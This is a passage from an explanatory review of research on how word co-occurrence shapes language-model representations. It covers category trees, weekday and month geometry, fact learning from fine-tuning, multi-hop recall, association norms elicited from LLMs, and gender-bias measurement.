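Categories form a tree, unlike the months, which have a natural order. Owls are birds, birds are animals, and animals are organisms. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same method to such trees. They take the categories from WordNet, a hand-built database of English word meanings, and measure the distance between two words as the number of steps between them in the tree.

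They first checked whether words closer together in the tree occur together more often in Wikipedia. On average they do, and the table entry for a distance of $d$ steps roughly follows

$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

Words one step apart in the taxonomic tree occur together about 1.8 times as often as by chance, compared with 1.2 times for words two steps apart and 1.05 times for three. Direct co-occurrence therefore contains some taxonomic information, even though it favors words that combine in sentences. But these are averages over thousands of pairs, and the signal for distantly related words is so weak that the count for any one pair is weak evidence of where the words belong in the tree.

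Nava and Wyart then prove what patterns such a table must have if the tree is regular and co-occurrence depends only on distance. The strongest pattern assigns the same number to all words at the same level. The next patterns divide the tree into branches, from broadest to narrowest. In a tree of organisms, one pattern separates plants from animals, the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and weaker ones distinguish a daisy from a poppy. Broad divisions are stronger because they depend on the links among many words, while a contrast between two flowers depends on only a few.

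The test used trees of 15 words in which every category has two subcategories. Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words and sampled up to 5,000 trees under each of 21 starting words, such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they measured how much the strongest predicted patterns overlapped with the strongest patterns in a set of word vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested word2vec-style embeddings and the output vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to turn its final hidden state into a probability for each token. Both sets of vectors overlapped with the predictions clearly more than they did after the researchers shuffled the words.

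The fit was much weaker for hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, though still better than with shuffled words. The researchers gave these models each word on its own and tested only one layer in each, which may have weakened the fit. The hierarchy is good evidence about the vectors Gemma uses to predict the next word, but weaker evidence about how models represent categories while they process text.

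The Dutch text networks matched everyday categories poorly, but that finding is compatible with these results, because a network can contain category structure that isn't its most obvious division. A program had to find the categories in the Dutch networks unaided, while Nava and Wyart supplied the tree and tested whether the vectors contained it.

The result also weakens one explanation for why the direction that turns "animal" into "bird" is nearly at right angles to the direction for "animal" itself. Other researchers, who had found this arrangement, argued that a model needs it to change one kind of animal into another without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angles in vectors made from their co-occurrence formula alone. The arrangement may still be useful to a model, but its existence does not show that the model developed it for that purpose.

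### Where words lie and how a model uses them

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B works as a continuous control. It fitted a smooth ring through the hidden states for the seven days, then moved a hidden state around the ring at constant speed, at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate settings.

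The researchers also looked for text that would put a hidden state between two days. Naming a clock time moved it by at most 6 degrees, and "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the researchers pushed the hidden state for "Wednesday" along the ring toward the next or previous day, the model's prediction of when a train would leave barely changed. In almost 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the days formed seven clusters with nothing in between. This is consistent with an explanation based on word counts, which give each of the seven words a position but don't produce the line that the researchers drew through them.

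A model may not use the circle of months for calendar arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, using the same 28 neurons as for ordinary sums, rather than moving six places around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Co-occurrence can therefore explain why the months form a circle without explaining how the model answers questions about them.

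### Facts learned from plain statements

An edge between "Canada" and "Toronto" does not show whether Toronto is the capital, the largest city or just a place that often appears in Canadian news. Language models can mistake such an association for a fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, cite earlier research in which models named Toronto as the capital because it appears so often with Canada. They also ran an experiment with invented facts, which no model could have learned before.

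The facts came in 20 linked pairs. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria, and Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of training texts stated each fact directly in ten wordings, while the other conveyed it indirectly. An indirect passage might give a color to each of several cities, with green for Copperton, and then add that the capital of Andoria is green. To learn the capital from this passage, a model has to connect the two statements, because the other cities also appear near "Andoria".

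Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on one set or the other, then tested them. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Example | Plain statements | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with several options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
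| Comparison | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on plain statements, the model answered every direct question but often failed when it had to use the facts in any other way. Using a larger model, Llama 3 70B, did not help. It scored 35.0% on the two-step questions after training on plain statements and 91.2% after training on indirect text, though Zhang and colleagues trained fewer of its parameters to save computing power.

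They also compared the probabilities the model gave to "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that has learned the fact should give it a much lower probability after "not". After training on plain statements, the two probabilities were almost the same, although the model gave Copperton a much higher probability than other cities. After training on indirect text, the model distinguished the two statements. A co-occurrence network has the same weakness as the model trained on plain statements, because a sentence and its negation add the same edge between "Andoria" and "Copperton".

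Zhang and colleagues conclude that the plain statements taught the models word co-occurrence, while the indirect text taught them facts. As further evidence, they restored parts of the network to their earlier state. After training on plain statements, direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers. After training on indirect text, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third.

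The two sets of texts may differ less clearly than their labels suggest. Every passage about a country has to include its true capital, so if the other cities vary from passage to passage, the true capital still appears with the country most often across the whole training set. A co-occurrence network built from either set would then link "Andoria" most strongly to "Copperton", even though the two models can do very different things with the fact. That would be an even stronger argument against inferring what a model has learned from such a network.

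#### What later experiments add

The failure with negation also occurs when the training text repeatedly labels a claim as false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on such documents, and the models came to treat the claim as true. One would expect this if fine-tuning mainly strengthened the links between the words in the claim. But both experiments involve fine-tuning, and ordinary facts appear in many more contexts during a model's original training.

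Two-step questions have received more attention. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), plain fine-tuning again failed on reversed and two-step questions, while a model with both facts in its prompt answered 95% of the two-step questions. The models can therefore combine facts in their prompt but have difficulty combining facts from memory.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation of the difficulty that does not rely on co-occurrence. Shi taught three models changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked who was head of state of that person's country. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. They recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. On the same kind of question about facts from their original training, they scored 51% to 54%.

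To answer such a question, a model has to work out which country "the country she is a citizen of" refers to, and then find that country's head of state. Shi found that fine-tuning had taught the models to say "Japan" but in most cases had left the hidden state for the phrase closer to the old country. Replacing that hidden state with the model's own hidden state for "Japan" raised one model's accuracy from 21–28% to about 54%. Shi then changed the training to pull the phrase's hidden state toward the one for the new country. The models answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly, without any two-step examples in training.

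Zhang and colleagues' models may have failed for the same reason, having stored the fact in a form that they could output but not use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a related account, in which the lower layers correctly identify the linking entity but the upper layers have learned mainly to turn it into an answer. However, the repair might not work as well on Zhang and colleagues' models, because Copperton was new to them, whereas Shi's models had already learned about the new country.

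Models also have trouble combining facts from their original training. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The models joined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, although they knew every fact involved. They joined four or more at most 12% of the time. When the facts were in the prompt, they joined up to three at least 94% of the time.

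Even some of the successes may not come from combining facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) points out that earlier tests did not control for whether the two facts had appeared together in the training text. If they had, a model could have learned the answer as one fact.

These results show that indirect paths in a graph can make a language model seem to know more than it does. A co-occurrence network of the plain statements contains a short path from "Andoria" through "Copperton" to "lion", so random-walk relatedness would connect the country with the animal, but the model trained on those statements usually could not. The months example carried the opposite risk, that a missing edge would make the model seem to know too little.

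### Co-occurrence over the course of training

The role of co-occurrence may change as a model learns. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening at the time. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech. Nothing in the codes connected "book" in a note to "book" in speech, so a model had to learn the link from the text.

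The researchers tested 100 nouns by checking how much a matching object in the scene helped the model predict the spoken word:

$$G=\text{average of }\log\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{matching scene})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{other scene})}$$

If the model gives "book" a probability of 4% when the scene contains a book and 1% when it contains a toy, the gain for this pair of scenes is log 4, or about 1.4. At each stage of training, Wu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in gain between words was explained by how often the two codes had appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens.

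In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the share of the variation in the gain that co-occurrence explained rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. In LSTMs, an older type of network, that share kept rising, but the gain stayed small. A transformer trained on dialogues about photographs, with image data in place of the notes, showed the same pattern as the other transformers, though less clearly.

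Wu and colleagues conclude that the models first rely on co-occurrence and later on something richer. They also identified parts of the middle layers that carry information from the object in the scene to where the model predicts the word. Disabling those parts made the predictions clearly worse, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the trained model uses information about the object in the scene, rather than just predicting words that were common in similar conversations.

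The falling share is weaker evidence than it seems. Once a model has learned both rare and common words, word frequency no longer explains the differences between them, even if every link came from co-occurrence. Wu and colleagues also counted only direct co-occurrence. Later gains could come from shared context, which a more complete analysis of the same text would detect.

### Facts that text seldom states

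*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that models trained on both images and text handle the typical colors of objects well, even when writers seldom mention them. The paper finds that "yellow banana" is a less likely phrase than "green banana", so a model that relied on direct co-occurrence should get the color of bananas wrong. But a color looks much the same on different objects, so a model can learn "yellow" and "banana" separately and combine them. Relations in time are harder to learn because the moments before a game look nothing like the moments before an exam, and only 0.2% of the training data contained the relevant words.

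Those models' training included pictures of bananas, so their success does not show that text is enough. For models trained only on text, the evidence is less direct. Karkada and colleagues cite research in which such models arranged the names of hues like a color wheel. This shows that text contains information about how colors relate to each other, but a model could represent those relations perfectly without representing which color a banana is.

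The experiment with the months suggests how a model might fill such a gap, since the embeddings recovered links missing from the table. But hundreds of seasonal words give consistent evidence of the order of the months, whereas "banana" shares contexts with "strawberry" and "plum", which differ from it in color, as well as with "lemon". A color that writers leave out may therefore be harder to recover than a month's place in the year.

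Xu and colleagues' odd-one-out test does not settle the question, because it used photographs of particular objects. Asking a current chatbot about bananas would not settle it either, because developers train many leading models on images as well as text.

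## Association networks built from a language model's answers

Researchers build an association network from a language model's answers by giving the model each cue many times and counting the responses. This works on any model that answers prompts, including commercial ones whose hidden states outsiders cannot inspect. It is less clear how closely such a network reflects what the model has learned.

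### The LLM World of Words

The LLM World of Words copies the design of Small World of Words. In *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) gave the 12,282 English cues from Small World of Words to three models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked each model for the first three words it associated with the cue. They ran it 100 times per cue, with each run standing in for one human participant. After they merged spelling variants and plurals, 11,545 cues remained.

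The prompt also contained a worked example, in which "sea" led to "water, beach, sun". An example shows a model which format to use and also suggests what kind of answer to give. These three words all name things at the seaside, and none is an opposite, a feeling or a rhyme. Without a second version of the prompt to compare, nobody can tell how much of the resulting network comes from the example.

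The responses from both people and models contained some noise. One person typed "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations", and Mistral often answered "input", "output" or "association", apparently repeating words from its instructions. Before comparing the networks, Abramski and colleagues removed words that are not in WordNet and edges based on a single response. They also treated the edges as undirected.

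| | People | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct responses, before filtering | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Words in the filtered network | 24,308 | 20,339 | 38,987 | 15,596 |
| Average neighbors per word | 26.1 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| Human edges missing from the model's network | – | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| Model's edges missing from the human network | – | 51% | 81% | 24% |

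The models differ from people in different ways. Haiku gave few distinct responses, but people share most of its edges. Llama gave nearly as many distinct responses as people did, and four fifths of its edges have no human counterpart. (The edge comparisons cover only words that occur in both networks.)

The share of human edges missing from the model networks, 69% to 84%, overstates the difference between people and models by an unknown amount. It counts an edge produced by two people the same as one produced by eighty. The South Florida retests showed that responses given by only one person are unreliable, and responses given by two are probably not much more stable. A second group of 100 people would therefore also miss many of the first group's edges, but Abramski and colleagues do not report how many.

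### A check on 50 primed words

Abramski and colleagues tested whether their networks could predict priming, the tendency to recognize a word faster after a related one. They took 50 target words from an existing experiment, each with a related and an unrelated prime. "Coral", for example, followed either "reef" or "snob". A program placed activation on the prime and let it spread through the network. At each step, every active word kept part of its activation and passed the rest to its neighbors, with more going along heavier edges. The researchers measured how much activation reached the target, after correcting for how well connected each word was.

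| | People | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size, related against unrelated prime | .870 | .859 | .869 | .866 |
| Correlation with human reaction time | −.626 | −.615 | −.614 | −.662 |

Higher activation correlated with faster reactions in all four networks, which Abramski and colleagues take as evidence that the data are valid. But the correlation is strongest in Haiku's network, which lacks 84% of the edges in the human network. Either those edges hardly matter for priming or the test cannot detect their absence.

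The second explanation is more likely. The effect size is calculated from ranks, and with 50 pairs it cannot exceed about .87. The human network is at this maximum, so it ordered all 50 pairs correctly, and the model networks are just below it. The pairs were also easy. An earlier version of the paper, *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2024), lists their human priming effects, the smallest of which is about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers apparently chose targets with unusually strong priming.

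Any network that places "coral" closer to "reef" than to "snob" will do well on such a test. The correlations with reaction time add little information, because they mostly reflect the same split between related and unrelated primes. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need word pairs that one network links and another does not.

### Temperature and variety

The number of distinct responses depends on the sampling temperature, which Abramski and colleagues did not report. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, could not find it in the published code and asked for it without success. Haiku's small vocabulary may therefore be due to the temperature setting as well as the model.

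Rodriguez and colleagues collected new data at four temperatures from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen2.5 32B. They used 490 of the Small World of Words cues, ran each 100 times and analyzed the first responses. They counted the distinct responses and also measured how typical of people the responses were. For a cue $c$ and response $r$, the typicality score is

$$T(c,r)=\frac{S(c,r)-\overline{S(c)}}{\text{SD}(c)}$$

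where $S(c,r)$ is the share of people who gave that response, and $\overline{S(c)}$ and $\text{SD}(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shares of all the different human responses to the cue.

A model's responses can score as more typical of people than people's own responses do. If 60% of people answer "banana" with "yellow" and four other responses get 10% each, the mean share is 20% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, "yellow" scores 2, the other four score −0.5, and a word that nobody gave scores −1. A model that always answers "yellow" averages 2, while people average 1 because 40% of them give other responses.

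| | Temperature | Distinct responses per cue | Average typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No setting matched people on both measures. At a temperature of 2, Mistral's responses were almost as varied as people's but much less typical. This makes sense because a higher temperature also brings in words that no person would say. Human variety has other sources, such as differences in where people grew up, which running one prompt 100 times does not reproduce.

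Qwen's answers hardly varied. It answered "beach" with "sand" in all 100 runs at a temperature of 1, while 47% of people gave that response. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical participant. In a network of such first responses, most cues would have one edge with nearly all the weight, so the weights would give almost no information about which words come second or third. The researchers link this behavior to Qwen's size, but Qwen also comes from a different developer and had different training. Three models are too few to separate these possible causes.

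A network built from less varied answers can still be useful for some purposes. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found reduced variety in two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Yet random-walk relatedness matched human judgments almost as well in the models' networks as in the human network.

### Which words the models give

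The models also responded with more common words than people did. On average, a person's response was about as frequent in Wikipedia as the cue. At a temperature of 1, Mistral's responses were about 1.6 times as frequent as their cues, Llama's 2.6 times and Qwen's 4.7 times. Rodriguez and colleagues call these differences modest because they account for under 1% of the variation between responses. The differences may also be a side effect of the low variety in the models' responses. The averages count each distinct response to a cue once, so rare words that only one person gave lower the human average.

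In the retrieval model that Gruenenfelder and colleagues used for people, such a preference could change which edge was strongest. Two language models that had learned the same relations could therefore still produce different networks.

People and models matched more closely on concreteness. Both tended to answer abstract cues with somewhat more concrete words, and changing the models' sampling temperature made almost no difference.

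#### Emotional words

Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, compared human and language model responses to 20 very pleasant and 20 very unpleasant Slovene words. They asked Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B (a model with extra training on Slovene) what each word reminded them of, without giving an example. The overlap with human responses was 14% for GaMS, 18% for Llama and 23% for Claude. For comparison, the overlap between people rarely exceeds 40%.

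Human responses to the unpleasant cues averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), while the models' responses averaged 0.25 to 0.29. People often answer a word with its opposite, which pulls the average toward the middle, but the models almost never did this. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this explains part of the difference. People also joked. One participant answered "death" with "why are bananas yellow", and the paper's title comes from another participant's rhyme for "truth".

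Each model gave only three responses per cue, and the researchers consider 40 cues too few for general conclusions. Still, if further tests confirmed the absence of opposites, it would be a real structural difference. Opposites often appear together in text, so a lack of examples in text would not explain their absence from the responses.

#### Psychological categories

Psychologists sort many trait words into categories, such as the "Big Five" dimensions of personality. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether the LLM World of Words networks recover these categories. They used three word lists, one each for personality, stereotypes about social groups, and moral values, and ran four programs to find communities in the networks.

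The models' communities partly matched the human ones, and did so better than random groupings of the same sizes. Mistral's were usually the closest. Even the human communities matched the psychologists' categories only modestly, similar to the Dutch result for birds and tools, so a model's poor match to those categories is weak evidence against it.

Zhang and Ma also predicted ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness with the nearest-neighbor method that Vankrunkelsven and colleagues had used for Dutch words. Human associations predicted all four best. Mistral was generally second on the three emotional dimensions, Haiku was second on concreteness, and Llama was last on all four.

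The earlier comparisons with text had not tested large language models on emotional tone, so this result partly fills the gap. However, it is based only on the answers of small models. The human network also draws on a wider range of responses than any model's network, which could give it an advantage even if the models represent emotional tone well internally.

### Comparing the answers with hidden states

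Schiekiera and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's associations reveal what it stores. They gave 5,000 common English nouns to eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in more than 17.5 million trials.

For free association, each model gave five responses to a cue in each of 126 runs, at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt again included a worked example. For forced choice, a program randomly divided the other 4,999 nouns into groups of up to 16, and the model picked the two nouns in each group that were most similar or closely related to the cue. Each noun appeared once per cue, which took 313 trials. Each task produced about 630 responses or choices per cue.

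The researchers applied PPMI to the counts from each task and computed the cosine between every pair of cues. They also computed cosines between the words' hidden states at each layer, with the words in several contexts, including ordinary web sentences and the task prompts. They then correlated the two sets of cosines across 500,000 word pairs. For comparison, they used fastText, the older neural model BERT, and the average similarities from the other seven models' hidden states. They also checked how many of a word's five nearest neighbors each source shared with the hidden states.

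| Source of similarities | Correlation with hidden states | Shared among the five nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | .74 | 51% |
| The model's forced choices | .43 | 20% |
| fastText | .20 | 15% |
| The model's free associations | .18 | 18% |
| BERT | .11 | 16% |

A model's own free associations had a slightly lower overall correlation with its hidden states than fastText, a set of word embeddings built without the model. The associations were slightly better at predicting a word's closest neighbors in the hidden states. The other models' hidden states predicted a model's hidden states far better than anything else did, so all eight models share much of the same arrangement of words.

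Schiekiera and colleagues therefore tested whether the answers carry information specific to the model that gave them. They fitted a regression on 80% of the words and used it to predict the similarities among the remaining 1,000. With fastText, BERT and the other models as predictors, the regression accounted for 56.9% of the variation on average. Adding forced choices raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free associations instead raised it by 0.2. With both added, the total was 58.7%, slightly below the 59.1% implied by the gain from forced choices alone. When the researchers skipped a standard step that subtracts the average hidden state, the gain from forced choices shrank to 0.4 points and the gain from free associations disappeared.

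Another test measured how well a classifier could identify, from the answers alone, which of the eight models had produced a word's similarities to other words. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choices and 58.7% of the time with free associations, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Free associations thus contain some information about the individual model, but much less than forced choices do.

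#### Why open answers did worse

Schiekiera and colleagues blame sparse data. In forced choice, all the selections come from the same 5,000 nouns, so two cues have many chances to share a selection. In free association, the models could answer with any word but kept repeating a few, giving about 22 different words per cue in more than 600 responses. As a result, most pairs of cues shared few or no responses.

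Suppose a model answers "lemon" with "sour" and "yellow", "gravy" with "meat" and "potato", and "violin" with "music" and "string". "Lemon" shares no answers with "gravy" or "violin", so its cosine with each is zero, even though lemon and gravy are both food. In forced choice, the model might pick "kitchen" for both "lemon" and "gravy" when the other candidates are words like "treaty" and "elbow", but it would be less likely to do so for "violin". The forced choices would then reflect a weak relation between "lemon" and "gravy" that does not appear in the free associations.

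The results fit this explanation. Nearly all random pairs of nouns are distantly related, and these pairs dominate the overall correlation, which is .43 for forced choice and .18 for free association. Among the five nearest neighbors, where shared responses are more common, forced choice leads by only two percentage points. Singular value decomposition also improved the free-association table's match with the hidden states, but hardly changed the match for forced choice. Aeschbach and colleagues had found the same lack of shared responses in their simulated people.

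Besides sparseness, the tasks differed in their instructions. Models were told to choose similar or closely related words in the forced-choice task, but to give whatever came to mind in the free-association task. Similarity is also close to what a cosine between hidden states measures, so some of the forced-choice advantage may come from the instructions rather than the list of candidates. Asking models to name the most similar words without a list would help separate the two effects.

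The score of .18 may also understate what a free-association network contains, because Schiekiera and colleagues compared cues by the responses they share and did not add indirect paths. A path such as "lemon", "juice", "drink", "soup", "gravy" might connect words that share no responses. Random walks, which follow such paths, improved the results for distantly related words in the English human data. Nobody has yet checked whether indirect paths bring a model's network closer to its hidden states.

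### Measuring bias through associations

One reason to build these networks is to find stereotypes that a model would not state if asked directly. In the 2024 version of their paper, Abramski and colleagues used the same spreading activation as in the priming check. They started from five female words, such as "woman" and "mother", and their male counterparts, and measured how much activation reached 50 adjectives from earlier research on job advertisements. Half the adjectives were stereotypically female, such as "gentle", and half were stereotypically male, such as "dominant".

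The table gives the effect sizes without their signs. A larger value means that the adjectives more consistently received more activation from the gender stereotypically associated with them.

| Adjectives | People | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female | .69 | .32 | .15 | .67 |
| Stereotypically male | .70 | .20 | .72 | .41 |

All four networks lean toward the stereotypes, but the models can't be ranked by bias because Llama appears the least biased on the female adjectives and the most biased on the male ones. A low value may also come from noise, since irrelevant responses such as "input" add random paths to the network and make the differences less consistent, even if the model has learned the stereotype.

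Mistral looked much less biased than people in the activation test, but reading the responses directly can lead to the opposite conclusion. Vintar and Javoršek describe an earlier study by Lavorati and colleagues in which a Mistral model answered "woman" with words such as "makeup" and "fashion", and "man" with "job", "career" and "computer". They consider these responses more stereotyped than the human ones. Both results could be correct, because makeup and careers are not personality traits, but a researcher who ran only one of the tests would get a misleading picture of the model.

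The 2025 version of the paper leaves out the gender results and merely suggests such an analysis as a possible use of the data.

#### Abstract words and gender

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) used the LLM World of Words to support their claim that people and language models associate abstract concepts with men and concrete ones with women. For each cue, they compared a human rating of concreteness with how "male" or "female" the responses were.

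The researchers computed the gender scores from embeddings, not from the association network. They subtracted the embeddings of female words from those of male words, such as "she" from "he", and averaged the differences to get a direction from female to male. A response's score is the cosine between its embedding and that direction. The researchers repeated this with 12 embedding models.

| Source of responses | Average correlation between concreteness and male score |
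|---|---|
| People | −.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | −.22 |
| Haiku | −.18 |
| Mistral | −.14 |

A negative correlation means that more abstract cues led to responses that scored as more male. Of 60 correlations, 51 were negative and statistically significant. Three were significantly positive, all from scoring the language models' responses with ConceptNet, embeddings that also draw on relations coded by experts. The 60 tests are not all independent, because they include the human responses twice, once as originally collected and once as Abramski and colleagues processed them.

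Guilbeault and Desikan conclude that people and models have internalized the bias. The pattern is fairly consistent but small, since a correlation of −.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation between cues. It could also arise without gender playing any part in the act of association. Rodriguez and colleagues found a correlation of .50 between the concreteness of cues and responses, so abstract cues tend to get abstract responses. Guilbeault and Desikan also show that their embeddings give abstract words slightly more male scores on average. Someone who answers "theory" with "logic" would then count as having made a male association, even if they connected the words only because both are abstract.

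For single words, the link between abstractness and male scores in the embeddings is weak, at −.085 on average. But averaging over many responses to a cue would make a slight tendency easier to detect, so this explanation could account for much of the result. Comparing responses of equal concreteness would test this. If abstract cues still led to more male words, the associations would provide information that the embeddings alone do not.

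#### What the hidden-state comparison means for bias studies

Free associations match hidden states only weakly, so it is risky to treat either gender result as a measurement of what a model has stored. The stereotypes could still be present in the hidden states, because the score of .18 is an average over all kinds of relations between nouns. A model's hidden states could represent gender clearly even if its free associations match them poorly on other relations. With open models, researchers can look for the stereotypes in the hidden states directly.

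Comparisons between models are especially doubtful. Free associations were much less reliable than forced choices for identifying the right model, and temperature, prompt wording and noise can change the network. Before calling one model more biased than another, a researcher should at least test both at the same temperature and with the same prompt, then repeat the test with a different prompt.

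For commercial models, Schiekiera and colleagues suggest forced choice, since it needs only the model's text output. A bias study could offer "woman" and "man" among the candidates for many occupations and traits, and vary the other candidates. But a model trained to avoid stereotypes might avoid stereotyped choices more than it would in free association, so a neutral result would not prove that its hidden states are neutral. If the concern is what users will read, the best test is to measure bias in the kind of text that people ask the model to write.
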